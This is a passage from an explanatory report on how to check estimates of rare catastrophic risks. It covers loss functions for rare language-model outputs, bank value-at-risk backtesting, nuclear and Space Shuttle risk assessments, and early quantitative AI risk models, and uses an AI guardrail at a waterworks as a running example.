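A tester who knows the true probability can compare the estimate with it directly, without waiting for the event. The Itakura–Saito loss is a common measure in research on estimating how often a language model produces a particular rare output. If the true probability is *q* and the estimate is *p*, the loss is *q*/*p* − ln(*q*/*p*) − 1. It depends only on the ratio *q*/*p*, so an estimate ten times too low has the same loss whether the true probability is one in 100,000 or one in a billion. However, the loss is infinite when the estimate is zero, and some estimators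 often return zero because they never find a case.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) introduced the Shifted-Power Bregman loss. For each probability *t* between the estimate and the truth, the loss multiplies the distance from *t* to the truth by 1/(*t* + *ε*)^*α*, then integrates over *t*. The small number *ε* keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero. A larger *α* gives more weight to probabilities near zero, so it penalizes underestimates more heavily relative to overestimates. With *α* = 2 and *ε* = 0, this is the Itakura–Saito loss.

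The table compares the penalties for two errors when the true probability is one in a million. The smaller penalty in each row is set to 1, and *ε* is small enough to ignore.

| Penalty | Estimate ten times too low | Estimate ten times too high |
|---|---|---|
| Brier | 1 | 100 |
| Log | 1 | 4.8 |
| Shifted-Power Bregman, *α* = 1.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Itakura–Saito | 4.8 | 1 |

The log score can impose an enormous penalty when a supposedly negligible event happens, but on average it penalizes estimates that are ten times too low less than estimates that are ten times too high. A guardrail needs the opposite if letting a dangerous action through is worse than blocking a safe one. The new loss lets the tester choose which error to penalize more, and has an optional setting that gives more weight to errors on the rarest events.

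Parulekar and Liu found that the ranking of the estimators they tested changed with *α*. The penalty also depends on *ε*. With *α* = 2 and *ε* equal to one in a trillion, an estimate of zero receives a penalty of about 990 when the true probability is one in a billion, and making *ε* ten times smaller raises that penalty about tenfold.

Both losses require the true probability. Parulekar and Liu took the true probabilities from a benchmark by Wu and Hilton, who ran small language models on about 4.3 billion random inputs. Wu and Hilton had also used these probabilities to adjust the estimates before scoring them, which avoided the infinite penalties. The new loss does not need that adjustment. Neither loss can score an estimate for the software installation at the waterworks, because nobody knows the true probability, whereas the Brier and log scores need only the outcome.

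### How likely and how bad

Apart from the rainfall methods, these scores treat an event as something that either happens or does not. Taleb (2019), in *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs*, objects that such forecasts are a poor guide to risk when losses have no practical upper limit. Suppose two forecasters agree that a loss above $1 billion has a probability of one in 1,000. One thinks losses have a thin tail, so a loss above $1 billion will usually not be far above it. The other thinks the probability of a loss above *K* falls in proportion to *K*^(−1.15), so losses above any high threshold average 1.15/0.15, or about 7.7, times that threshold. The forecasters expect very different damage, but they receive identical Brier and log penalties whatever happens.

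In *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020), Taleb shows that giving a distribution fatter tails can lower the chance of an outcome more than one standard deviation from the average while raising the expected consequences. A good record on yes-or-no questions may therefore be weak evidence that a forecaster understands the danger.

Taleb and colleagues later aimed a version of this criticism at Tetlock's research on unusually accurate forecasters. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) replied in *False Dichotomy Alert* that forecasting tournaments were never meant to map the tails of distributions, and that people can work on better probability estimates and on awareness of systemic risk at the same time. This seems right, since expected damage depends on both the chance of crossing the threshold and the size of the loss beyond it. But they also concede that a good tournament record is not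 evidence about the size of extreme losses.

Forecasters can recover some of the missing information by answering the same question at several levels, such as losses above $1 billion, $10 billion and $100 billion. Taleb points out that matching an open-ended loss exactly would take an infinite series of such questions. A few might be enough for the waterworks, where the number of customers limits how many people bad water can poison. The guardrail would then need a separate threshold for each level of harm, and the highest levels, where errors matter most, would have the fewest past cases to check against.

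## How banks test their estimates of large losses

Banks that trade stocks, bonds and currencies estimate every day how much they could lose, and they learn the actual result a day later. This gives them many outcomes to check their estimates against. Since the late 1990s, bank supervisors have compared the estimates with the results in a standard test. Banks that fail it have to hold more capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses.

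Value-at-risk is the loss that a bank should exceed on only a stated small share of days. If a bank's one-day value-at-risk at the 1% level (which regulators call 99% value-at-risk) is $10 million, it should lose more than $10 million on about one trading day in a hundred. Expected shortfall is the average loss on those bad days. A bank that loses $11 million on every bad day can have the same value-at-risk as one that loses $500 million, but its expected shortfall is $489 million smaller.

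### The traffic-light test

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision (1996) set out the test in *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"*, and national authorities then wrote it into their own rules. The supervisor counts the exceptions, which are days when the loss exceeded the 1% value-at-risk, over the most recent 250 trading days (about a year). An accurate model produces 2.5 exceptions on average. A bank with up to four exceptions is in the green zone, where the supervisor takes no action. Five to nine exceptions put it in the yellow zone, and ten or more in the red zone.

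The 1996 rules multiplied a bank's value-at-risk by three to set its capital. The multiplier rose to 3.4 after five exceptions, 3.85 after nine and 4 after ten. Five exceptions in 250 days suggest a true rate of 2%. Under a normal distribution, the loss that a bank exceeds on 1% of days is about 1.14 times the loss it exceeds on 2% of days, and multiplying 3 by 1.14 gives about 3.4. Real trading losses have fatter tails than a normal distribution, so the correction may be too small.

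The Committee published the probability of each number of exceptions for accurate and inaccurate models, assuming that exceptions are independent. The table groups those probabilities by zone.

| True exception rate | Green (0–4) | Yellow (5–9) | Red (10 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (accurate model) | 89.2% | 10.8% | 0.03% |
| 2% | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 3% | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 5% | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

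An accurate model therefore leaves the green zone in about one year in nine, and a model with twice the permitted rate of exceptions stays in it 44% of the time. No other cutoff avoids both errors. If supervisors acted only at seven or more exceptions, they would wrongly flag an accurate model just 1.4% of the time, but they would miss the inaccurate one 76% of the time. The Committee chose three zones for this reason. In the yellow zone the bank has to show that its model is sound, and in the red zone the penalty is close to automatic.

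Repeating the test makes it easier to detect an inaccurate model. A model with a 2% exception rate has about a 4% chance of staying in the green zone four years in a row, compared with 63% for an accurate model. But these figures assume that the model and the markets stay the same for four years, and banks revise their models much more often than that.

Supervisors also have to decide which profit or loss to compare with the model's estimate. The model assumes that the bank's positions do not change during the day, but traders buy and sell constantly and earn fees. Fees can hide a bad model by offsetting losses, and trading during the day can produce an exception even when the model is sound. The Committee asked banks to develop two comparisons, one with their actual results and one with the results they would have had if they had kept the previous evening's positions.

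### Counting exceptions and looking for clusters

The traffic-light test ignores models that are too cautious. The economist Paul Kupiec proposed a test in 1995 that catches errors in both directions. If a model's intended exception rate is *p* and a record of *n* days contains *x* exceptions, the test statistic is

2[*x* ln((*x*/*n*)/*p*) + (*n* − *x*) ln((1 − *x*/*n*)/(1 − *p*))].

This statistic measures how much better the observed rate fits the record than the intended rate does. When the model is right and the record is long, it exceeds 3.84 about 5% of the time. For a 1% model and 250 days, it is 1.96 with five exceptions and 5.50 with seven. It is 5.03 with no exceptions, so a year without any is also grounds for rejecting the model. The test is no better than the traffic light at detecting a bad model. When the true rate is 2%, it rejects the 1% model only about 24% of the time.

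Exceptions can also bunch together, even if their total is right, when a bank's model reacts slowly to rising market volatility. Peter Christoffersen's 1998 test compares the chance of an exception on the day after an exception with the chance on the day after a normal day. Suppose two banks each have four exceptions in 250 days, which puts both in the green zone. One bank's exceptions are weeks apart, and its statistic is 0.13. The other's fall on four consecutive days, so its large losses pile up, and its statistic is 23.5. The cutoff is again 3.84, so the test rejects only the second bank's model.

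Christoffersen's test compares only neighbouring days, so it can miss exceptions that come every third day during a bad month. Neither test measures the size of the losses.

### Banks' records before and during the financial crisis

Before the crisis of 2007–2009, banks mostly had too few exceptions. Pérignon, Deng and Wang (2008), in *Do Banks Overstate Their Value-at-Risk?*, extracted daily results from the graphs in the annual reports of Canada's six largest commercial banks. They found two exceptions in 7,354 trading days, while an accurate model would have produced about 74. The traffic-light test would have put every year in the green zone, but Kupiec's test would have rejected the models overwhelmingly.

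Part of the explanation may be that supervisors penalize banks for too many exceptions but not for too few. This can't be the full explanation, because overstating value-at-risk also raises a bank's capital requirement. Fee income may also have helped keep losses within the forecast.

O'Brien and Szerszen (2014), in *An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk During and Before the Financial Crisis*, found that large US banks' estimates were highly conservative before the crisis, but that during it losses exceeded the estimates too often and in clusters. A simple statistical model that raises its forecast after volatile days did better in the crisis than the banks' own models.

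The Basel Committee had foreseen something like this in 1996. It wrote that no value-at-risk model is immune to a change in how markets behave, because every such model relies on past behaviour. It also said that ten exceptions with one shared cause might deserve a different response from ten separate ones, though only in extraordinary circumstances. Years of cautious estimates in calm markets did not show that the models would give cautious, or even adequate, estimates in a crisis, and results from any quiet period have the same limitation.

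### Whether anyone can test expected shortfall

The crisis strengthened the case for expected shortfall, which takes account of how large the worst losses are, but a theoretical result seemed to make it untestable. Statisticians call a quantity elicitable if forecasts of it have a proper scoring rule, as forecasts of probabilities do. Value-at-risk is elicitable. At the 1% level, for example, a proper rule charges the forecaster 99 cents for every dollar by which the loss exceeds the forecast and one cent for every dollar by which the loss falls below it. Tilmann Gneiting pointed out in 2011 that expected shortfall has no proper scoring rule.

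A small example shows why. Suppose one portfolio loses $5 million every day, and another loses $10 million on 1% of days and nothing on the rest. Over the worst 2% of days, both have an expected shortfall of $5 million. Now suppose a coin toss decides each day which portfolio the bank holds. The bank then loses $10 million on 0.5% of days and $5 million on 50% of days, so its expected shortfall is $6.25 million. If a penalty were always lowest on average when the forecast equaled the expected shortfall, $5 million would be the best forecast for each portfolio. It would also be the best forecast for the mixture, because the mixture's expected penalty for any forecast is the average of the two portfolios' expected penalties. The mixture's expected shortfall is $6.25 million, so no such penalty can exist.

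*Regression Based Expected Shortfall Backtesting* (2018) explains that nearly all value-at-risk tests rely on a simple sequence of exceptions, and that expected shortfall has no equivalent. Most proposed tests of expected shortfall therefore check a closely related quantity instead.

Acerbi and Székely replied in 2014 that elicitability matters for ranking rival models but not for testing whether one model is right. One of their tests divides each loss that exceeded value-at-risk by the expected shortfall forecast for that day, then adds up the results. Over 250 days at the 2.5% level, the sum should average 6.25 if the forecasts are right. Eight exceptions with losses averaging 1.5 times the forecast would give 12. To judge whether 12 is too high, the tester simulates many years from the bank's forecast distributions and counts how often the sum gets that large. The sum rises with both the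 number of exceptions and their size.

Fissler, Ziegel and Gneiting (2015), in *Expected Shortfall is jointly elicitable with Value at Risk*, also offered a way to rank models. Although no penalty works for expected shortfall alone, some work for expected shortfall and value-at-risk together. The coin-toss argument does not apply to the pair, because the two portfolios have the same expected shortfall but different values-at-risk, $5 million and zero. A supervisor can therefore check whether a bank's forecasts of the pair have a lower average penalty than a standard model's.

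Another approach, in *Multinomial VaR Backtests* (2016), is to count exceptions at several increasingly extreme levels of value-at-risk. The average of the values-at-risk at these levels is a good approximation of expected shortfall, so a bank that has the right number of exceptions at each level probably has its expected shortfall about right too. With four evenly spaced levels starting from 2.5%, the most extreme is 0.625%, and if the model is accurate, losses exceed that value-at-risk about 1.6 times a year. Banks can therefore test expected shortfall, but they have the least data on the largest losses, which are the reason for using it.

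### The current rules and who has adopted them

Under the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, banks that use their own models now set capital for most trading risks from expected shortfall over the worst 2.5% of outcomes. They must calibrate it to the most stressful 12 months in a history that goes back at least to 2007. The backtest still counts exceptions to one-day value-at-risk at the 1% level. The Basel Committee kept the zones, and the maximum penalty still raises the multiplier by a third, now from 1.5 to 2.

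The supervisor thus uses expected shortfall to set capital but tests a different measure. If losses follow a normal distribution, the two are nearly equal, at 2.34 and 2.33 standard deviations. If the chance of a loss above *K* falls in proportion to *K*^(−2), expected shortfall is about 26% larger than the tested measure. A model that assumed a normal distribution could then pass the backtest while underestimating expected shortfall.

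An individual trading desk loses the right to use its model if it has more than 12 exceptions in a year at the 1% level or more than 30 at the 2.5% level. These limits are generous. By the 1996 probabilities, a desk whose 1% exceptions occur at three times the intended rate has about a 96% chance of staying within the limit of 12.

Desks also have to pass a profit and loss attribution test, which compares the daily profit or loss implied by the risk model's pricing with the figure from the bank's main pricing systems. The two series must be strongly correlated and have similar distributions over 250 days. Because the test uses every day, not just the two or three worst, it can reveal that a model leaves out something that moves prices, unless the omission has no effect on ordinary days.

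When market prices are too scarce to model a risk, the bank has to use a stress scenario at least as severe as the expected shortfall standard. If the supervisor accepts none of the bank's scenarios, the bank must assume the maximum possible loss.

Few of the largest banking centres apply these rules in full. According to the Council of the EU, the European Commission postponed them until January 2027 and then had no power to delay them again, so in June 2026 it adopted temporary changes instead. The Brussels Times' *EU adjusts Basel III rules to prevent market distortions for European banks* explains that these include a multiplier that offsets increases in capital for three years from January 2027, unless the European Parliament or the Council objects. Reuters' *EU delays bank risk capital framework by three years, awaiting US, standards* calls this a three-year delay. The final reforms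 were still unsettled in December, when *EC likely to ditch standardised rebate in final FRTB reforms* (Wilkes, 2026) reported on the Commission's likely changes.

Britain plans to apply the internal model rules from January 2028, a year after the rest of the package, according to HM Treasury. Bautzer and Wilkes (2026) reported in *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal* that the United States had a proposal but no deadline as of May.

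Banks can avoid the tests by using the standardised approach, in which the regulator's formula sets how much capital they must hold. The Bank of England describes this approach as simpler but says it typically requires more capital. Wood (2026) reports in *Already under FRTB, some banks hope for modelling reprieve* that Bank of Montreal and UBS, which already operate under the new rules, both chose it. If many other banks do the same, supervisors will have fewer models to test, and strict testing will have discouraged modelling more than it improved it.

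### A loss expected once in a thousand years

The same rules also require banks to hold capital against the chance that the companies and governments whose bonds and shares they trade will default. Banks base this capital on a one-year value-at-risk at the 0.1% level, a loss they should exceed in only one year in a thousand. No bank has enough data to backtest this estimate, because a traffic-light test with the same statistical power as the daily one would need 2.5 expected exceptions, or 2,500 years of results. Pooling 100 banks over 25 years would give 2,500 bank-years, but a single recession can hit all 100 banks at once, so the results would be far from independent.

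The Basel Committee acknowledges that direct validation of estimates of large losses by standard backtesting "will not be possible". It tells banks to rely on stress tests, scenarios and varying the model's assumptions, and not to limit these to events that have already happened. Such checks can reveal that a model gives absurd answers when several large borrowers fail together, but they can't distinguish a loss that occurs once in 1,000 years from one that occurs once in 300.

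The Committee also sets minimum values for some of the inputs. A bank must assume that every borrower has at least a 0.03% chance of defaulting within a year. By the rule of three, a bank would need 10,000 independent borrower-years without a default to support a figure that low.

### From trading losses to catastrophes

Several features of this system would suit a guardrail that estimates the probability of catastrophe. The supervisor fixes the number of trials, the definition of an exception and the response to each count before any results arrive, so nobody can excuse a bad year by changing the test. A day on which the bank fails to produce an estimate counts as an exception, and a guardrail's operator could likewise count every action that went ahead without an estimate as a failure. When the number of exceptions falls in the yellow zone, the bank has to defend its model.

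The floor on default probabilities is harder to copy. If a guardrail could never report a probability below 0.03% and its harm threshold were one in a million, it would block every action. A floor below the threshold would let actions through, but someone would have to justify it with evidence, which is the original problem.

A bank's model makes 250 testable predictions a year at a level where exceptions are routine, but testing a guardrail's claimed failure rate of one in a million takes millions of actions. Even after 2.5 million actions, a guardrail that failed twice as often as claimed would still pass the traffic-light test 44% of the time.

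Penalties also work differently for banks and guardrails. A bank survives most exceptions and must then hold more capital, which gives it a reason to improve its model before the next one. A penalty after a catastrophe would come too late for the people harmed, so penalties for a guardrail would have to depend on something that happens earlier and more often, such as errors in its estimates of minor harms. A supervisor could check 250 such estimates in a year. But the banks' history shows the weakness of this substitute, because their loss estimates looked more than conservative enough on ordinary days until 2007.

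## Fault trees and event trees compared with the accident record

A bank can check its loss model against a few exceptions every year, but a nuclear reactor or a waterworks may run for decades without the accident its operators most fear. Engineers therefore split the accident into smaller failures that happen often enough to count, such as a stuck valve or a dead sensor, and calculate how often those failures would combine into a disaster. The nuclear industry has used this method, called probabilistic risk assessment, for about 50 years, long enough to compare some of its results with real accidents.

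### One small tree

Suppose an AI agent installs new software at the waterworks, and the accident to avoid is a dangerous overdose of chlorine reaching people's homes. The analyst first lists the initiating events, the first things that could go wrong. Here there is only one, an installation that sets the dose far too high. The new software might contain a wrong setting, or the installation might corrupt the old one. Either is enough, so the analyst joins them with an OR gate and adds their probabilities. If each happens in one installation in 100, the chance of an overdose setting is just under one in 50.

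Two chlorine sensors monitor the outlet, and either can stop the pump. The automatic shut-off fails only if both sensors fail, so the analyst joins the two failures with an AND gate and multiplies their probabilities. If each sensor fails one time in 1,000 and the failures are independent, both fail one time in a million.

A fault tree is a diagram like this one, which works backwards from a failure to its possible causes. An event tree runs forwards from the initiating event and branches at each safeguard according to whether it works or fails. The last safeguard at the waterworks is an operator, who fails to notice the overdose in time in one case out of 10. Multiplying the probabilities along the worst branch (1/50 × 1/1,000,000 × 1/10) gives one catastrophe in 500 million installations. A full analysis would add up the probabilities of all the branches that end in the accident.

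The inputs are estimates, so the analyst gives each one a range. A computer draws a value from every range, multiplies them, and repeats this thousands of times to get a range for the result. Suppose each of the four inputs (the overdose rate, the two sensors' failure rates and the operator's error rate) could be too high or too low by a factor of three. If the errors are independent, some of them cancel, and the result could be off by a factor of about nine. But two sensors of the same model have the same unknown failure rate, so any error in it counts twice, and the factor rises to about 15.

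A plant can check an estimated sensor failure rate of one in 1,000 by testing the sensor 10,000 times and seeing whether it fails about ten times. It is much harder to check the multiplication that combines such rates into the probability of an accident.

### Failures that share a cause

Multiplying the sensors' failure rates assumes that the sensors fail independently. But the same technician may have calibrated both wrongly, or one flood may reach both. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. If each sensor fails one time in 1,000, and 10% of those failures come from a cause that also disables the other sensor, shared causes disable both one time in 10,000. Independent failures add less than one in a million. A third identical sensor would hardly help if the shared cause disabled it too.

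The operator may also depend on the sensors. If both falsely read normal, the control room screen shows nothing wrong and the operator will almost certainly miss the overdose.

| Assumption | Shut-off fails | Operator misses it | Catastrophe per installation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All failures independent | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 500 million |
| 10% of sensor failures shared | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 5 million |
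| The operator also relies on the sensors | 1 in 10,000 | Almost certain | 1 in 500,000 |

The estimate rises a thousandfold from the first row to the last, although neither sensor's failure rate changes. In the last row, it is twice the harm threshold of one in a million.

Shared failures are also harder to measure than single ones. Testing both of the plant's sensors together 10,000 times should produce about ten failures of each but only one shared failure, and there is a 37% chance of no shared failures. The OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency runs a database of such events and explains, on its page for the *International Common-cause Failure Data Exchange (ICDE) Project*, that they are too rare for any one country's experience to cover them.

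### The Reactor Safety Study and its review

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published the first detailed assessment of this kind, the *Reactor Safety Study*, in 1975. The study took 60 people three years and cost about $4 million. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, directed the team, which used event trees to define thousands of accident paths and fault trees to estimate how often each safety system would fail. The team put the chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year, and estimated that its accident probabilities could be off by a factor of five in either direction. For 100 reactors, it put the chance of an accident that killed 1,000 or more people at one in a million per year, the same as its estimate for a meteorite killing that many.

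At the time, reactors of this type had run commercially for some 200 reactor-years without a core melt. By the rule of three, that record was consistent with a rate as high as one in 67 per reactor-year, so it was too short to establish whether the team was right. The team conceded that it could not prove it had considered every accident sequence, but thought it was unlikely to have missed one that would significantly change the overall risk.

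NRC then asked a group under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the work. The *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978) called the method sound. But the group could not tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low, and they believed the error ranges were greatly understated. They blamed thin data, an inadequate treatment of common-cause failures, and faulty statistics. They were also not convinced that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by people added as little risk as the study claimed.

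Other errors made the study's estimates too high. For example, the study could not quantify human adaptability. Lewis and colleagues cited the 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama as an example of this adaptability. A worker using a candle to look for air leaks started the fire, which damaged cables for many safety systems at once, but the operators improvised and kept the fuel cool. Lewis agreed in a television interview, *Nuclear Reactors* on The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, that the study's findings might be right but that there was no way to measure whether they were.

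The utilities' research body, the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), had published its own reviews of the study. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, prepared by a consulting firm, argued that the study's average estimate was most likely 12 times too high and that its error ranges were 13 times too narrow. The two sides therefore agreed that the study understated its uncertainty, and disagreed mainly about the direction of the error.

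### Core melts since 1975

In March 1979, about six months after the Lewis report, part of the core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open, cooling water escaped, and operators who misread the situation cut back the emergency cooling. US commercial reactors had by then run for several hundred reactor-years. At a rate of one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of a core melt in the first 400 would have been about 2%.

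Rasmussen's team had identified small leaks of cooling water and human error as important sources of risk, and Lewis and colleagues had complained that NRC's priorities did not reflect this. But according to Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014), in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, the team's calculation left out the main reason the leak at Three Mile Island became a core melt, which was that the control room lacked adequate equipment to diagnose the problem. At Chernobyl in 1986, operators took harmful actions of a kind that risk analyses at the time did not cover.

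Benjamin and colleagues count three core-melt accidents, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, in about 15,000 reactor-years. That is one per 5,000 reactor-years, four times the study's rate. They regard only Fukushima as a risk that analysts already knew about, and one accident in 15,000 reactor-years is close to the study's rate. On this reading, the study erred mostly by leaving out causes, though a single accident is far too little evidence to confirm the rest of the calculation.

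Three accidents are a small sample. If the study's figure of one in 20,000 were the true rate, the chance of three or more accidents in 15,000 reactor-years would be about 4%. A 95% confidence interval for the rate runs from about one in 24,000 to one in 1,700, which just includes the study's figure. The comparison is also somewhat unfair, because the study covered only American water-cooled reactors and Chernobyl was a Soviet design with a graphite core.

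The number of core-melt accidents depends on whether the meltdowns at Fukushima count as one event or three. Three reactors melted there after a single tsunami, a common-cause failure across whole reactors, so *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) gives a range of three to five events. In *How safe is nuclear power*, Rose and Sweeting (2016) had to use data from the *Guardian* newspaper and the energy researcher Benjamin Sovacool because the International Atomic Energy Agency has no public list of accidents. They estimated one core-melt accident in 3,704 reactor-years, which implies that more than one could happen somewhere in the world within a decade.

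The world's reactors then ran from 2012 to 2024 without another core melt, which adds about 5,500 reactor-years to the record. The chance of no melt in that time is about 23% at Rose and Sweeting's rate and 76% at the Reactor Safety Study's, so the melt-free period is mild evidence for the Study's lower rate.

Defenders of the calculated rates can argue that a worldwide average exaggerates the risk of today's plants because the industry learns from its accidents. The Reactor Safety Study warned against applying its figures to the reactors of 2000, which it predicted would be safer. Rose and Sweeting found little or no such learning in the accident record, depending on the database. But there have been so few core melts that only a large improvement would be detectable.

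Other researchers have looked at costs, for which there are more data. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis* compared simulated accident costs with those of 99 real events and concluded that the safety analyses underestimated the frequency of events costing over $1 billion by about a factor of 100. In *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power*, Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2016) compiled 216 accidents and incidents. They estimated that, with 388 reactors in operation, there is a 50% chance of an event at least as costly as Fukushima every 60 to 150 years, which works out at between one in 34,000 and one in 84,000 per reactor per year. The Reactor Safety Study's largest estimate of property damage was about $14 billion, roughly $60 billion in 2016 prices, with a probability of one in a billion. Wheatley and colleagues estimated that Fukushima will cost at least $170 billion, though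 the two totals do not cover exactly the same expenses.

These top-down estimates also have weaknesses. They pool reactors of different designs, ages and countries, and an estimate of Fukushima-scale events depends on extrapolating from smaller ones. The reference class problem arises here again. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015) cites nuclear experts who think that each reactor is so unusual that nobody can assign a risk to a particular plant.

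### The Space Shuttle

NASA made little use of probabilistic risk assessment in the Shuttle's early years. IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989) quotes a former NASA head of reliability who declared that statistics counted for nothing. According to a newspaper report reproduced in Westgard's *Re-assessing Risk Assessment* (2011), managers in the early 1980s put the chance of losing a Shuttle and its crew at one in 100,000, while engineers thought it was closer to one in 100. The physicist Richard Feynman described the same gap in his appendix to the official report on the 1986 loss of Challenger.

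By the managers' estimate, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for more than 270 years and expected to lose one. It launched 135 and lost two, Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003. If the managers had been right, the chance of losing two or more would have been about one in a million. The engineers' estimate gives an expected 1.35 losses in 135 launches, which fits the record well.

But the early flights were more dangerous than the average. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) used a detailed model based on 30 years of flights to recalculate the risk at each stage of the programme. It estimated the risk on the first flight at one in 12, with no appreciable improvement in the first 25 flights. Earlier analysts had given figures from one in 35 to one in 10,000. The one in 12 figure is also a model estimate, not a measured frequency, but it is compatible with the 24 successful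 flights before Challenger, because a vehicle with that risk on every flight has about a 12% chance of surviving 24 flights.

Benjamin and colleagues removed from this model what NASA had learned from the two accidents, to estimate how much of the danger analysts had missed. They estimated that before Challenger's last flight, the true risk was about five times what a detailed analysis would have shown. In the Challenger accident, hot gas leaked past a seal in a booster rocket and struck the external fuel tank. In the Columbia accident, foam insulation broke off the tank and punctured the wing. Tests of separate subsystems tend to miss interactions like these, and NASA could not afford enough tests of the whole vehicle to demonstrate a low risk. John Shannon, the Shuttle programme's manager, said in 2011 that there had been no way to know the real risk at the time, collectSPACE reported.

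A change can also open a new path to an accident. When NASA stopped using Freon to apply foam to the tank, more debris struck the Shuttle, and the estimated risk rose by about 80%.

Other rockets show the same pattern. Cross and Vesely, in *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data*, explain that new rockets fail significantly more often than risk assessments predict because the assessments usually describe a mature vehicle. Benjamin and colleagues estimate that the initial risk was about ten times the known risk for the Soviet rocket family that includes Soyuz, and about three times for the American Atlas. They estimate that the initial and known risks were about equal for Delta, which engineers based on an earlier rocket whose weak parts they had replaced. In this respect, an AI agent with new abilities is more like the first Soyuz than the first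 Delta.

### Several teams, one plant

Where there are no accidents to count, researchers can compare several teams' analyses of the same plant. In a European project, seven teams assessed an ammonia storage site with a 15,000-tonne refrigerated tank. Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues (2002), in *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments*, report large differences in the frequencies that the teams gave to the same accidents. The teams that used probabilities largely agreed about which accidents were more likely, so the rankings were more reliable than the frequencies. Lauridsen and colleagues also cite an earlier exercise in which each team's error range was much narrower than the spread of the teams' estimates, so at least some of those ranges must have missed the right answer.

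Dependence causes some of the largest disagreements. *International case study comparing PSA modeling approaches for nuclear digital I&C* (Porthin, Shin and colleagues, 2023) describes how six organisations modelled the digital protection system of a fictional reactor. All had the same description and invented failure data, but they made different choices about which components could fail together, and their first results varied so much that nobody could learn anything else from the comparison. The teams then agreed on a cautious definition, which made the models comparable but could not show whose original choice was right.

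These exercises measure whether analysts agree, which is a weaker test than checking whether their estimates are accurate. If every team overlooks the same hazard, their results can match and all be wrong.

### Which errors a test can find

A fault tree or event tree can give the wrong probability if a component's failure rate is wrong, if the analyst treated dependent failures as independent, or if the tree omits a path to the accident.

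Failure rates are the easiest inputs to test if the data come from similar equipment in similar conditions. A sensor that fails one time in 1,000 on a clean test bench may fail more often in a damp pump house.

Tests can also find some dependence, but only if they run the parts together, and they need many more trials. At the waterworks, testing each sensor on a different day would measure both failure rates correctly but never reveal that a power cut disables both.

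Nobody can test for a missing path directly, because the tester would have to know what to look for. Lewis and colleagues wrote that no tree can be complete in a mathematical sense, and that analysts should aim to show that whatever they left out is small. Programmes that study near misses can expose some missing paths before they cause a disaster. Past projects give a rough idea of how much was left out. Benjamin and colleagues estimate that the total risk of a core melt in 1975 was four to ten times what the Reactor Safety Study predicted. The same factor may not apply to a different technology.

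### Too many steps

Some critics complain that trees can also make a danger look too small by dividing it into many steps. If an analyst lists six things that must all go wrong at the waterworks and gives each a probability of 10%, the product is one in a million. Each 10% may seem high on its own, but every figure after the first should be the probability of that step given that all the earlier ones have happened. If software has already corrupted the dose and got past the first safeguard, the fault is probably of a kind that can get past the others too. With 10% for the first step and 50% for each of the other five, the product is about one in 320, more than 3,000 times higher.

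A long list of steps also hides other routes to the same outcome. Contaminated water might reach homes without the fourth step if a maintenance crew had opened a bypass, and a single chain of AND gates cannot represent that route. People sometimes call this mistake the multiple-stage fallacy. Analysts can avoid it while still dividing events into steps, by estimating conditional probabilities and adding the alternative routes. The asteroid estimate avoids this problem because the arrival rate of asteroids does not depend on where cities are.

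Splitting a hazard into separate causes can also push an estimate up. If an analyst lists 20 alternative causes and gives each a probability of at least one in 1,000, because smaller numbers feel reckless, the total will be at least about 2% whatever the evidence.

### Risk trees for AI

Researchers have begun to use these methods for AI. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) proposes a framework that traces paths from a hazard to its harms and estimates the likelihood and severity of each harm. It acknowledges that AI systems are harder to assess than traditional engineered systems because they adapt to new contexts and their inner workings are difficult to interpret. It also holds that the most dependable quantitative assurances about advanced AI will be provable ones.

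Work on cyberattacks has been more quantitative. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) starts from attack scenarios and breaks the risk into factors, including the probability that each required tactic succeeds and the damage from a successful attack. Analysts first estimate the risk from attackers who use little or no AI. Experts then estimate how much AI would change each factor, given evidence such as a model's score on a benchmark. A computer draws many values from the experts' ranges, as in the waterworks example, to produce a distribution for the total risk.

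*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) shows how little data such a step can rest on. The researchers invited 20 specialists, and 11 estimated how much an AI model's ability to solve hacking puzzles of a given difficulty would help a criminal group develop and deploy malware. The researchers fitted a curve to the answers and concluded that the models of the time, such as OpenAI's o1, might raise the group's chance of success by 5–10%. The estimate summarises expert opinion, and nobody had compared it with the success rates of real criminals with and without AI.

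*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) links the factors in a Bayesian network, a diagram that can represent dependence between steps, and compares estimates by human experts with estimates by language models. If the two agreed, language models could update the figures with little effort. But that agreement would have the same limits as agreement between teams at the ammonia plant, because the experts and the models may draw on the same published reports and make the same mistakes.

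Analysts could check parts of these models against outcomes. Police and insurers record some attacks, so analysts can check the estimates for attackers without AI against those records, although many victims never report attacks. Analysts can also test a forecast that AI will raise the number of successful attacks by a given percentage, but defenders change their methods too, and records seldom show whether an attacker used AI.

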